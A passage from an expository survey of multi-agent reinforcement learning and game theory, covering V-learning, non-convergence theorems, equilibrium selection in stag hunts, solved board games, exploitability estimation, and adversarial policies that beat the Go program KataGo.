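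Suppose that a player reaches state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. The player draws an action from the current mix, receives reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. The player updates the value of the state,
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\left(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
and caps the value used in later updates at $H+1-h$, the most that anyone can still earn.
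3. The player passes the action and its loss, $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$, to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which returns a new mix for this state and step.

The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks as a state is visited more often, so rarely visited states keep high values, which draws players towards them. The step size gives recent visits more weight because the estimates for later steps have improved by then. With $H = 10$, the 100th visit has a weight of 0.1, ten times its weight in a plain average.

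An adversarial bandit algorithm observes only the loss of the action it chose, yet over time it does almost as well as the best fixed action, however the losses change. This guarantee holds even when the other players are learning too, and no player needs to observe the others' actions. If every player uses such an algorithm, none could have gained much by opting out of the recorded play in advance and choosing a fixed action, so that play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* describes this as a folklore result for one-shot games. V-learning extends the result to games with states by running an adversarial bandit algorithm at every state and step.

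V-learning and the version of it in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* both need $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where $A$ is the number of actions available to a single player. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and an error of 0.1, this comes to 10 billion episodes. The earlier centralised method that Jin and colleagues compare it with needs $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, or $10^{20}$ episodes in the same example. With a different bandit algorithm, V-learning finds a correlated equilibrium instead, but needs more episodes by another factor of $A$.

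### What the players get from V-learning

The strategies at the end of training are not the solution. To play the learned equilibrium, the players replay moments from training together:

1. A shared random seed picks one training episode.
2. At each step, the seed picks an earlier visit to the current state at that step, from before the chosen episode, with recent visits more likely.
3. Each player uses the mix they had on that visit, and the episode of that visit becomes the chosen episode for the next step.

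The resulting strategy depends on the time step, the shared seed, and the states the players have already visited. It isn't a Markov strategy, because those earlier states affect which episodes the seed can pick.

It is generally not a Nash equilibrium either, because the shared seed correlates the players' actions. Suppose two drivers on a narrow road both kept left in half of their recent training and both kept right in the other half. If they replay the same moment, they pass safely, but if each picks a moment independently, they crash half the time. In two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues prove that players can use separate seeds and still reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games, learning a Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, according to *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), so the difficulty is statistical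 as well as computational.

Daskalakis and colleagues, who proved that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find, also give an algorithm that learns a time-dependent Markov one. The algorithm runs in stages and works backward from the last step within each stage, so the strategies for later steps are fixed before it learns the earlier ones. It also keeps old strategies that reach rarely visited states. The players still need shared randomness, but they no longer need to track past states. The bound is $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, again up to constants and logarithms. In the example above, both this bound and the centralised method's are $10^{20}$. Adding ten more players would raise the centralised bound to $10^{30}$ and leave this one unchanged.

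Making the output stationary as well is hard even in games where one player controls all the transitions. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove that finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each. The players can still efficiently learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in which a seed picks a stationary strategy for each of them at the start, and they keep to it. The Markov version is harder because its rule must draw the players' actions afresh at every step, while the seed can coordinate play across all states and visits.

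### Impossibility theorems and their premises

Several theorems show that learning rules fail to reach Nash equilibria, but each covers only certain kinds of rule. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, under which players know their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth uncoupled rule that depends only on current strategies converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

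Matching pennies illustrates the reason. When player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1 is indifferent. For any mix that player 1 might then be using, some payoffs for player 2 would make the current pair of strategies the only equilibrium. Player 1 doesn't know player 2's payoffs, so the rule must leave player 1 at rest at every such mix. Near the equilibrium, each player's movement can thus depend only on how far the other player is from it. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' distances from one half, then to first order

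$$\dot{x} = b\,y, \qquad \dot{y} = c\,x$$

for some constants $b$ and $c$. The eigenvalues of this system are $\pm\sqrt{bc}$, which add up to zero, so they can't both have the negative real parts that would pull the players in.

Optimistic gradient steps converge in matching pennies because they also use the previous gradient, so the premise that only current strategies matter does not hold for them. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell themselves showed that players who remember past play and experiment at random can reach approximate equilibria in every finite one-shot game, though the search may take an extremely long time. The policy gradient result covers only potential games rather than every game, and V-learning does not aim for Nash equilibrium.

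A theorem by Milionis and co-authors in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) applies to learning rules whether or not they are uncoupled. They summarise it as showing that in some games, any dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that the theorem shows only that in some degenerate games, no rule converges to precisely the set of Nash equilibria. A rule that moves players straight towards one fixed equilibrium converges from every starting point in every game, but it moves them away from any other equilibrium they start at. Path following also leads to a single equilibrium and need not leave players at rest at the others. Such methods have to find the equilibrium first, however, so the 2026 paper argues that the real obstacle to natural learning rules is computational complexity.

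The third result concerns linear-quadratic games, in which states and actions are continuous, the next state is linear in the current state and actions, and costs are quadratic. Mazumdar and co-authors showed in 2019 that in some general-sum games of this kind, for almost every starting point, players who follow their own policy gradients fail to converge to the Nash equilibrium. A one-shot game shows how this can happen. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ at a cost of $x^2/2 + 2xy$, and player 2 chooses $y$ at a cost of $y^2/2 + 2xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x - y$ by $1 + \eta$, so the players approach the equilibrium only if they start with $x = y$.

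Later methods avoid this by changing the game or the order of the updates. Zhang and colleagues note that nested gradient methods, in which one player optimises fully before the other takes a step, converge to equilibrium in zero-sum linear-quadratic games. This result therefore covers neither general-sum payoffs nor simultaneous updates. Hambly, Xu and Yang proved in 2021 that natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, converges in general-sum games that end after a fixed number of steps, if the transitions contain enough random noise.

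### Players with independent states

It also helps when each player has a private state that only they can affect, as in Etesami's games. Robots that move separately but share a workspace are one example. Etesami describes each player's strategy by its occupancy, the long-run share of time the player spends in each pair of private state and action. Because the private states evolve independently, a player's average payoff is linear in their own occupancy when the others' occupancies are fixed. The stochastic game then behaves like a one-shot game with occupancies in place of mixed strategies.

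In Etesami's algorithm, each player sees only their own state, action and payoff, and updates their strategy after every step. A player revises their estimate of how their state changes only when the number of times they have taken some action in some state has doubled. Earlier methods for unknown transitions required players to hold their strategies fixed for whole episodes and to signal when an episode ended, but this algorithm needs no such coordination. With ten players who each have ten private states, there are ten billion joint states, but the algorithm's error bound depends on how long each player takes to explore their own ten.

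Without further assumptions, the guarantee covers only the record of play. Etesami proves that the current strategies converge to an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium if the game satisfies global variational stability, a condition that goes back to Mertikopoulos and Zhou. With linear payoffs, it requires an equilibrium $\rho^*$ such that

$$\sum_i \left[u_i(\rho_i^*, \rho_{-i}) - u_i(\rho_i, \rho_{-i})\right] > 0$$

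for all other occupancies $\rho$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. In other words, if each player considers switching to their part of the equilibrium while the others stay put, the gains must add up to more than zero.

This is a strong assumption. In matching pennies, one player's gain from such a switch always equals the other's loss, so the sum is zero and the condition fails. It also fails in any game with two strict equilibria, because at one of them every player would lose by switching alone to its strategy in the other. Even when the condition holds, Etesami proves convergence only in the limit and gives no bound on how long it takes.

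A game can also have both independent states and a potential. Etesami cites a 2026 result by Jordan and Kamgarpour for Markov potential games in which each player sees only part of their own private state. The players can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium without communicating, using a quasipolynomial amount of data and computation.

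## Which equilibrium each method reaches

Most of the convergence results so far guarantee that a method reaches some equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. This makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria give the players the same payoffs and are interchangeable. If $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are equilibria, so is $(x, y')$, because $x$ guarantees player 1 the value of the game and $y'$ stops player 1 from getting more. Two players can therefore compute their strategies separately, even by different methods, and still play an equilibrium. In general-sum games, equilibria can give the players different payoffs and may not be interchangeable.

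### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other player hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag pays $4q$ on average, so it is better than hunting hare only if $q$ is above 3/4. The game has three equilibria. Both players can hunt stag, for a total of 8, or both can hunt hare, for a total of 6. They can also each hunt stag with probability 3/4, for an expected total of 6. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players prefer it to the others. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that hare is the better choice against a partner who hunts stag or hare with equal probability.

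Independent gradient learners who start by hunting stag with probability 1/2 end up hunting hare. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability $q$, the slope of a hunter's payoff is $4q - 3$. This is $-1$ at the start, so both hunt stag less often, which makes stag even less attractive. With a step size of 0.1, their probabilities of hunting stag are 0.5, 0.4, 0.26, 0.064 and then 0. Neither can then gain by deviating alone, so their exploitability is zero, although both could earn more by hunting stag together. With small, equal steps, the learners reach stag only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 3/2, which happens in one of eight random starts on average.

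Path following from uniform play also leads to the hare equilibrium. Along the logit path, the probability of hunting stag falls from 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.28 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.06 at $\lambda = 1$.

An analyst who lists all the equilibria can choose stag. One way to list them is to go through every pair of action sets that the players might use and solve for the probabilities that make each player indifferent. There are nine pairs here, but more than a million in a one-shot game with ten actions per player.

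### Adding a second state

Suppose that a joint stag catch leads to a second hunting ground, where the players hunt once more for the same payoffs. Any other outcome of the first hunt ends the game. If the second hunt is worth $v$ to each player, hunting stag in the first state pays $(4 + \gamma v)q$, so the threshold falls from 3/4 to

$$\frac{3}{4 + \gamma v}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.39 if the players will hunt stag in the second state and 0.45 if they will hunt hare there. Gradient learners who start at 1/2 in both states now learn to hunt stag in the first and hare in the second. They earn 6.7 each, compared with 7.6 for hunting stag in both states.

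The discount factor can also change which equilibrium a selection rule picks. A rule that always picks the risk-dominant equilibrium chooses hare in the second state, so $v = 3$. In the first state, it then chooses stag if $\gamma > 2/3$ and hare if $\gamma < 2/3$.

A continuation value can also raise the threshold. If the game moves to the second state only when both players catch hare, and both will hunt hare there, the threshold in the first state is 0.85 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

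### What determines the outcome

In backward induction and Nash-Q, the equilibrium reached depends on the rule for choosing among equilibria at each state. Adalat and colleagues choose the one with the highest total payoff and break ties in favour of the worst-off player. Under this rule, the players hunt stag in both hunting grounds. But choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at every state doesn't always maximize the total over the whole game, because the threat of a worse equilibrium later can sustain cooperation now.

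Suppose two players first choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector earns 2.5 and the other player 0. They then play the stag hunt, in one state if both cooperated and in another if not. If the rule picks stag in both states, defecting doesn't reduce later payoffs, so both defect and earn $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. If it picks hare only after a defection, cooperating earns 5.6 and defecting alone earns 5.2, so both cooperate.

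The equilibrium a gradient method reaches depends mostly on where it starts. In their work on gradient play, Zhang and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium of a Markov potential game is a local maximum of the potential, so learners that start nearby stay there. Equilibria in which the players use every action are saddle points, which learners tend to leave.

Relative step sizes also affect which equilibrium the hunters reach. When one hunter starts out hunting stag with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9, both end up hunting hare if their step sizes are small and equal. If the first hunter's step size is four times the second's, both end up hunting stag, because the first hunter adapts while the second is still mostly hunting stag.

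Exploration can favour the safer equilibrium. A partner who acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise hunts stag will hunt stag with total probability $1 - \epsilon/2$. When $\epsilon$ is above 1/2, that probability is below 3/4, so hare is the better reply. Agents that explore this much early in training may learn to hunt hare before the exploration fades.

Shared rewards make stag easier to reach. If each hunter receives the total payoff, hunting stag yields $3 + 5q$ and hunting hare yields $6 - 3q$, so the threshold falls to 3/8 and learners who start at 1/2 reach stag. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, and learners who both start below 3/8 end there. Training a single agent to choose both actions avoids this problem because gradient ascent then stops only at a global optimum, whereas separate learners with identical rewards can stop at any Nash equilibrium.

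### Taking the partner's learning into account

An agent can also account for its partner's learning. In the original stag hunt, the more often one hunter hunts stag, the more the other gains by doing the same. If each hunter maximises the payoff they will get after the partner's next gradient step of size 0.1, two hunters who start with the same probability of hunting stag reach the stag equilibrium whenever that probability is above 0.58, instead of 0.75.

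In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested a correction of this kind. On a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of them and the corrected version from 42.6%. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of 100 runs and the corrected version in 37%. Correcting only for the agent's own future learning made no difference in either game. A permanent correction can make the players settle away from equilibrium, so Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend phasing it out once the players are close to the equilibrium they want.

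The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together, agents that corrected only for the partner's learning averaged a return of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But one of the 25 runs returned 117, which accounts for almost the whole average, and the median was zero for every method.

### Noisy learning

Random mistakes can also move players out of a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders their action and picks $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the payoff $a$ would earn against the others' current actions. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

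In a one-shot potential game, the long-run share of time that players spend at each joint action is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ is the potential of that joint action. As $\beta$ grows and the noise vanishes, play concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential. Outcomes that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable.

The outcome with the highest potential isn't necessarily the best one for the players. The original stag hunt has a potential of 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 2$, both players hunt hare about 98% of the time. A hunter who switches by mistake loses 1 if both were hunting stag and 3 if both were hunting hare, so the players stay at hare much longer. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) gives a similar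 explanation for why hare can prevail under another family of noisy learning rules.

Selection is more predictable if one equilibrium offers both high payoffs and protection against a partner's mistakes, which is not the case in the stag hunt. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that large enough populations select such an equilibrium in the long run, whatever the learners' fixed attitudes to risk.

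If each hunter receives the total payoff, the potential is 8 at joint stag and 6 at joint hare, so log-linear learning favours stag. But players who start at hare can leave only after someone hunts stag by mistake, which lowers the reward from 6 to 3. At $\beta = 2$, they take about 800 rounds on average to reach stag and spend 98% of their time there in the long run. At $\beta = 5$, the long-run share rises above 99.99%, but reaching stag takes about 6.5 million rounds.

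Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first bound on this time that covers all potential games. With $N$ players, $A$ actions each and a potential between 0 and 1, the number of rounds that guarantees an expected potential within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum grows like $e^{4\beta}$, where $\beta$ has to be roughly

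$$\frac{\ln(A^N/\varepsilon)}{\max(\varepsilon, \Delta)}$$

and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best potential. For two players with four actions each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, their theorem requires about $10^{26}$ rounds, though learning may be much faster in a particular game. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of players. Maddux and colleagues note that this is unavoidable in general because maximising an arbitrary potential is NP-hard, but they prove a bound that is polynomial in the number of players when the players are interchangeable.

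Noisy learning can also select equilibria in games with states. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024), the players estimate action values at every state and step, then apply a learning rule for one-shot games, treating those values as payoffs. In a Markov potential game with a fixed number of steps, log-linear learning leaves only potential-maximising strategies as the noise vanishes.

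A rule by Marden and co-authors favours the highest total payoff. Under this rule, content players almost always repeat the same action, while discontent players act at random. A discontent player who earns $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability $\epsilon^{1-r}$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, this probability is 1 for the highest reward but 0.1 for a reward of 0.5, so players mostly settle where rewards are high. The selected outcome may not be an equilibrium, but another rule selects the best pure equilibrium if one exists.

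The same paper compares log-linear learning with Marden's rule in a two-stage stag hunt. Hunting stag gives each player 3.75, but only if both choose it in both stages, while hunting hare together gives each 1. Over 100 runs of 10,000 iterations, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and Marden's rule on stag. The approach has no bound on convergence time, and players need to observe each other's actions. Marden's rule also requires every group of players to be affected by the others' actions at every state.

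### Learning experiments and unfamiliar partners

Whether learners reach stag depends partly on the payoffs researchers choose. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms reached stag in all of their 30 runs, while the others did not do so consistently. In that game, stag is the better choice if the partner hunts it with probability above 1/2, so the test was easier than the earlier stag hunt.

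*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, again with a threshold of 1/2. The agents choose actions by a smoothed rule and vary in risk aversion. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag, earning a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare, earning about 20. When the partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its trained strategy, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return than the hare hunters.

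Smoothing also makes equilibrium selection less sensitive to small payoff errors if it is strong enough to leave only one equilibrium, because that equilibrium then changes gradually with the payoffs. In the original stag hunt, logit choice at $\lambda = 10$ smooths too little and still has three equilibria.

Agents trained together may develop conventions that fail with other partners. In the friendly version of hide-or-run, both players earn 1 if exactly one of them acts. One training run may end with the runner running and the thrower waiting, and another with the runner hiding and the thrower throwing. Both pairs play perfectly. If the runner from the first run plays with the thrower from the second, both act and earn 0. The other two players hide and wait forever, and also earn 0. Each original pair has zero exploitability, so only testing agents from different runs together reveals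 the problem.

Gonzales and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in Overcooked. When a partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their original return. The least risk-averse agents, those with smoothing alone and those trained with a Nash-based method kept less than 40%. The researchers also paired agents that were trained by different algorithms and had never played together. Moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as their Nash-trained partners. This comparison shows which member of a pair earned more, but not whether the two cooperated as well as agents trained together. Deliveries earn a team reward, so the difference in earnings may come mainly from the extra rewards for intermediate steps such as loading a pot.

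### The cost of asking for the best equilibrium

Finding the best equilibrium can be hard even when finding some equilibrium is trivial. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, turn any logical formula with $n$ variables into a symmetric two-player one-shot game. It is always an equilibrium for both players to choose a default action and earn 0. The only other equilibria correspond one-to-one to the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. In each of these, both players randomise evenly over $n$ actions that represent the assignment, and each earns 1.

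Deciding whether the players can do better than 0 in equilibrium is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. Deciding whether the game has more than one equilibrium is equally hard. These results also apply to stochastic games, which include one-shot games.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium may be hard. According to *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Hazan and Krauthgamer showed that finding one with a nearly optimal total payoff is as hard as the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of vertices, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) describes the conjecture that, for small hidden groups, no algorithm is much faster than $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the number of vertices. In *Inapproximability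 Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) derived similar lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so it no longer supports those bounds. The planted clique conjecture is a separate assumption.

In one-shot games, a linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. However, *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) reports von Stengel and Forges's proof that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in sequential games with hidden information, even with two players who have identical payoffs.

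In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) study undiscounted, turn-based stochastic games that each player either wins or loses. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a game has an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1. If the players must use stationary strategies, deciding whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is possible but NP-hard. They also point out that an earlier algorithm for finding an equilibrium may return one in which everybody loses, even if the game has another in which everybody wins.

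## Large games: approximation and measured exploitability

Exact methods, and learning methods that store an entry for every state, become impractical long before games reach the size of most real problems. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the ten agents move on a 10 × 10 grid and may share squares, there are $10^{20}$ arrangements. Each additional yes-or-no variable, such as whether a door is open, doubles that number. Even without such variables, a table of one player's action values would have about $10^{27}$ entries, and a computer that processed $10^{18}$ entries per second would take about 31 years to complete one round of value iteration. For this reason, Adalat and colleagues learn strategies without writing down a transition model.

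Programs have nevertheless solved some very large board games by using their special structure. For most other large games, researchers train neural networks. The convergence theorems no longer apply to these, so the researchers have to measure how exploitable the resulting strategies are.

### Solved board games

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the outcome under perfect play. A weak solution also gives strategies that achieve this outcome from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the outcome from every position that can arise.

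Strong solutions often come from retrograde analysis, which works backward from finished positions, like backward induction. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a frequent tool for solving games and lists Nine Men's Morris, awari and checkers among the games solved so far. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) covers every position of the standard Connect Four board. On a second board, with six columns and eight rows, the computation processed 31.9 trillion positions in under 18 hours, using 110 GB of memory. It allocated only about a billion nodes because it stores sets of positions as compressed graphs.

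Weak solutions can skip most positions. A proof that a player can secure a draw needs only one good move at each of that player's turns, though it must cover every move the opponent could make. With ten moves per position and 58 moves per game, there are $10^{58}$ possible games but only about $10^{29}$ lines in such a proof. Many lines lead to the same position, which reduces the work further.

Othello has about $10^{28}$ positions, and Takizawa proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The proof began with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, not counting reflections and rotations. An existing Othello program estimated the value of each, and Takizawa picked 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would imply a draw from the start. Confirming them meant solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions. At the reported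 speed, a single 3 GHz processor core would need over 1,300 years to do this.

The resulting program never loses from the starting position, but it may fail to win after the opponent blunders. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) fixes this problem for 6 × 6 Othello, using 43 billion positions compared with 1.3 billion for a weak solution.

Go is much harder. The largest boards solved in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) have 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board. Part of the difficulty is the positional superko rule, which forbids recreating any earlier board position. The state has to include the game's whole history, because two identical boards can have different values if different moves led to them. Solvers normally save time by storing the result for a position and reusing it whenever the position recurs, but under this rule the stored result may be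 wrong. Kharma and Schintke worked out when a stored proof remains valid. Mainly, the new history must not already contain a board that the winner has to create. Reusing proofs cut the search by a factor of about 6,000, and their program solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes on six threads, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best. The rule also changes the result on the 4 × 7 board, where Black wins by 28 points under a simpler rule but by only 12 under positional superko.

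All these games are zero-sum and turn-based, with no chance moves or hidden information, and the savings depend on those properties. When players move simultaneously, a proof generally has to cover several moves for both sides, because a good strategy may have to randomize among them.

### How deep multi-agent learning scales

Deep multi-agent learning replaces tables with neural networks. A network takes a description of the state and returns action probabilities or values, so it can be applied to states that did not appear in training. But updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the convergence proofs for value iteration and minimax-Q, which assume a separate table entry for each state, no longer apply.

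A two-state example shows the risk. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and $\gamma = 0.9$, so both true values are zero. The learner stores one number $w$ instead of a table, and estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and of state 2 as $2w$. If $w$ is positive, an update at state 1 moves $w$ towards $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, which raises it. An update at state 2 moves $2w$ towards $1.8w$, which lowers $w$, but by less. With a gradient step size of 0.1 and equally many updates at each state, $w$ keeps growing by almost 4% per pair of updates, whereas a table would converge to zero.

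In self-play, the same network, or a copy of it, plays every side, so the opposition gets stronger as the learner does. Games visit only the situations that the current strategies produce, so we can no longer assume that learning covers every state and action. Simultaneous updates can also make the strategies circle an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that naive self-play can even end at maximally exploitable strategies.

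Centralised training with decentralised execution is a common design for teams. During training, a critic network receives the full state and every agent's action, while each agent's own network receives only what that agent will observe in play. The critic's estimates therefore don't go out of date merely because a teammate now chooses a different action. Comparing millions of joint actions would still take too long, so many methods assume that the team's value is a sum, or another simple combination, of one term per agent. Each agent can then maximise its own term, but the learner may be unable to represent the true values. In the friendly version of hide-or-run with $\gamma = 0$, where both players earn 1 if exactly one of them acts, the closest sum assigns 1/2 to all four joint actions, so the players have no reason to prefer any of them. V-learning avoids joint-action tables without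 this assumption, but it needs a separate entry for every state.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2017, trains a population of strategies. Each round has three steps:

1. Play the strategies in the population against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve that table as a one-shot game, which gives a mix of strategies.
3. Train a new strategy against the mix and add it to the population.

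In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper in the first round. The solution of that two-strategy game is to always play paper, so the second round adds scissors. The solution of the full table is then to play each strategy a third of the time. If step 3 finds exact best responses, the process converges to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, though Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that it can need exponentially many rounds. PSRO instead uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response. If training finds no improvement, the current mix is safe against the strategies in the population, but an untried strategy may still beat it.

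### Estimating exploitability from below

Exploitability depends on each player's best response, which takes too much computation to find in a large game. Researchers usually freeze the strategies under test and train an adversary against them instead. The adversary can't do better than a best response, so its gain is a lower bound on the best response's gain.

In Go, a perfect player who takes each colour half the time wins at least half of all games if draws are impossible. A player that loses 97% of its games to an adversary therefore falls at least 47 percentage points short of what perfect play guarantees. If the adversary loses every game, the player may still be exploitable, because a different adversary might win. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes ISMCTS-BR, an algorithm that searches more thoroughly for a best response by combining learning with tree search, but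 its result is still only a lower bound on exploitability.

A thousand test games determine a particular adversary's win rate to within about three percentage points, but playing more games against it doesn't show how well a better adversary could do. For the same reason, Adalat and colleagues give confidence bounds on how often their learned strategies achieve each agent's goal, but use only a limited search for better responses to assess whether an agent could gain by deviating.

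Matches between programs are even weaker evidence. A player who always chooses rock beats every opponent who always chooses scissors, but is still as exploitable as possible. In a solved game, one can instead check each move against the known optimal strategy. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study that did this for Nim, a matchstick game, and found that learning patterns was not enough to master it.

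### Adversaries against superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and co-authors, 2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

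The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger. The attack worked even when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move, and one of its discoverers learned to carry it out without a computer.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new adversaries against each. KataGo's own developers had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training games. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original type was at fault. The results include:

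| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
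| Nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the move would repeat an earlier board.

Every defence that included examples of an attack worked well against that attack. The version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. That training used 8% as much computation as the defence. The separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5% as much computation to train as its victim.

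*Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that more search by the defending program reduces the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Attackers could still usually find a new weakness with less compute than defenders needed to train a new program.

Go is a turn-based zero-sum game, so it has a deterministic strategy that no adversary can exploit. KataGo is exploitable because its estimates are bad for positions that rarely came up in its training, not because it fails to randomise. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. They suggest that population methods like PSRO might do better, but they did not test this.

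### Games with hidden information

Poker and Stratego go beyond the basic model of a stochastic game because the players can't see the whole state. A player's strategy depends on their information state, which is everything they have observed and done so far. A position also has no fixed value to store in a table. For example, whether calling a bet in poker is wise with a given hand can depend on how often the opponent bluffs. Simultaneous moves are a mild form of hidden information, since one can describe them as turns in which the first move is hidden from the second player.

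Two-player zero-sum games of this kind still have equilibria that limit a player's losses. The standard exact method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), reduces regret separately at every information state, and its average strategy converges to equilibrium.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five such games within about two minutes. One is a version of liar's dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, whereas the benchmark in most earlier work, a small poker game, has 936.

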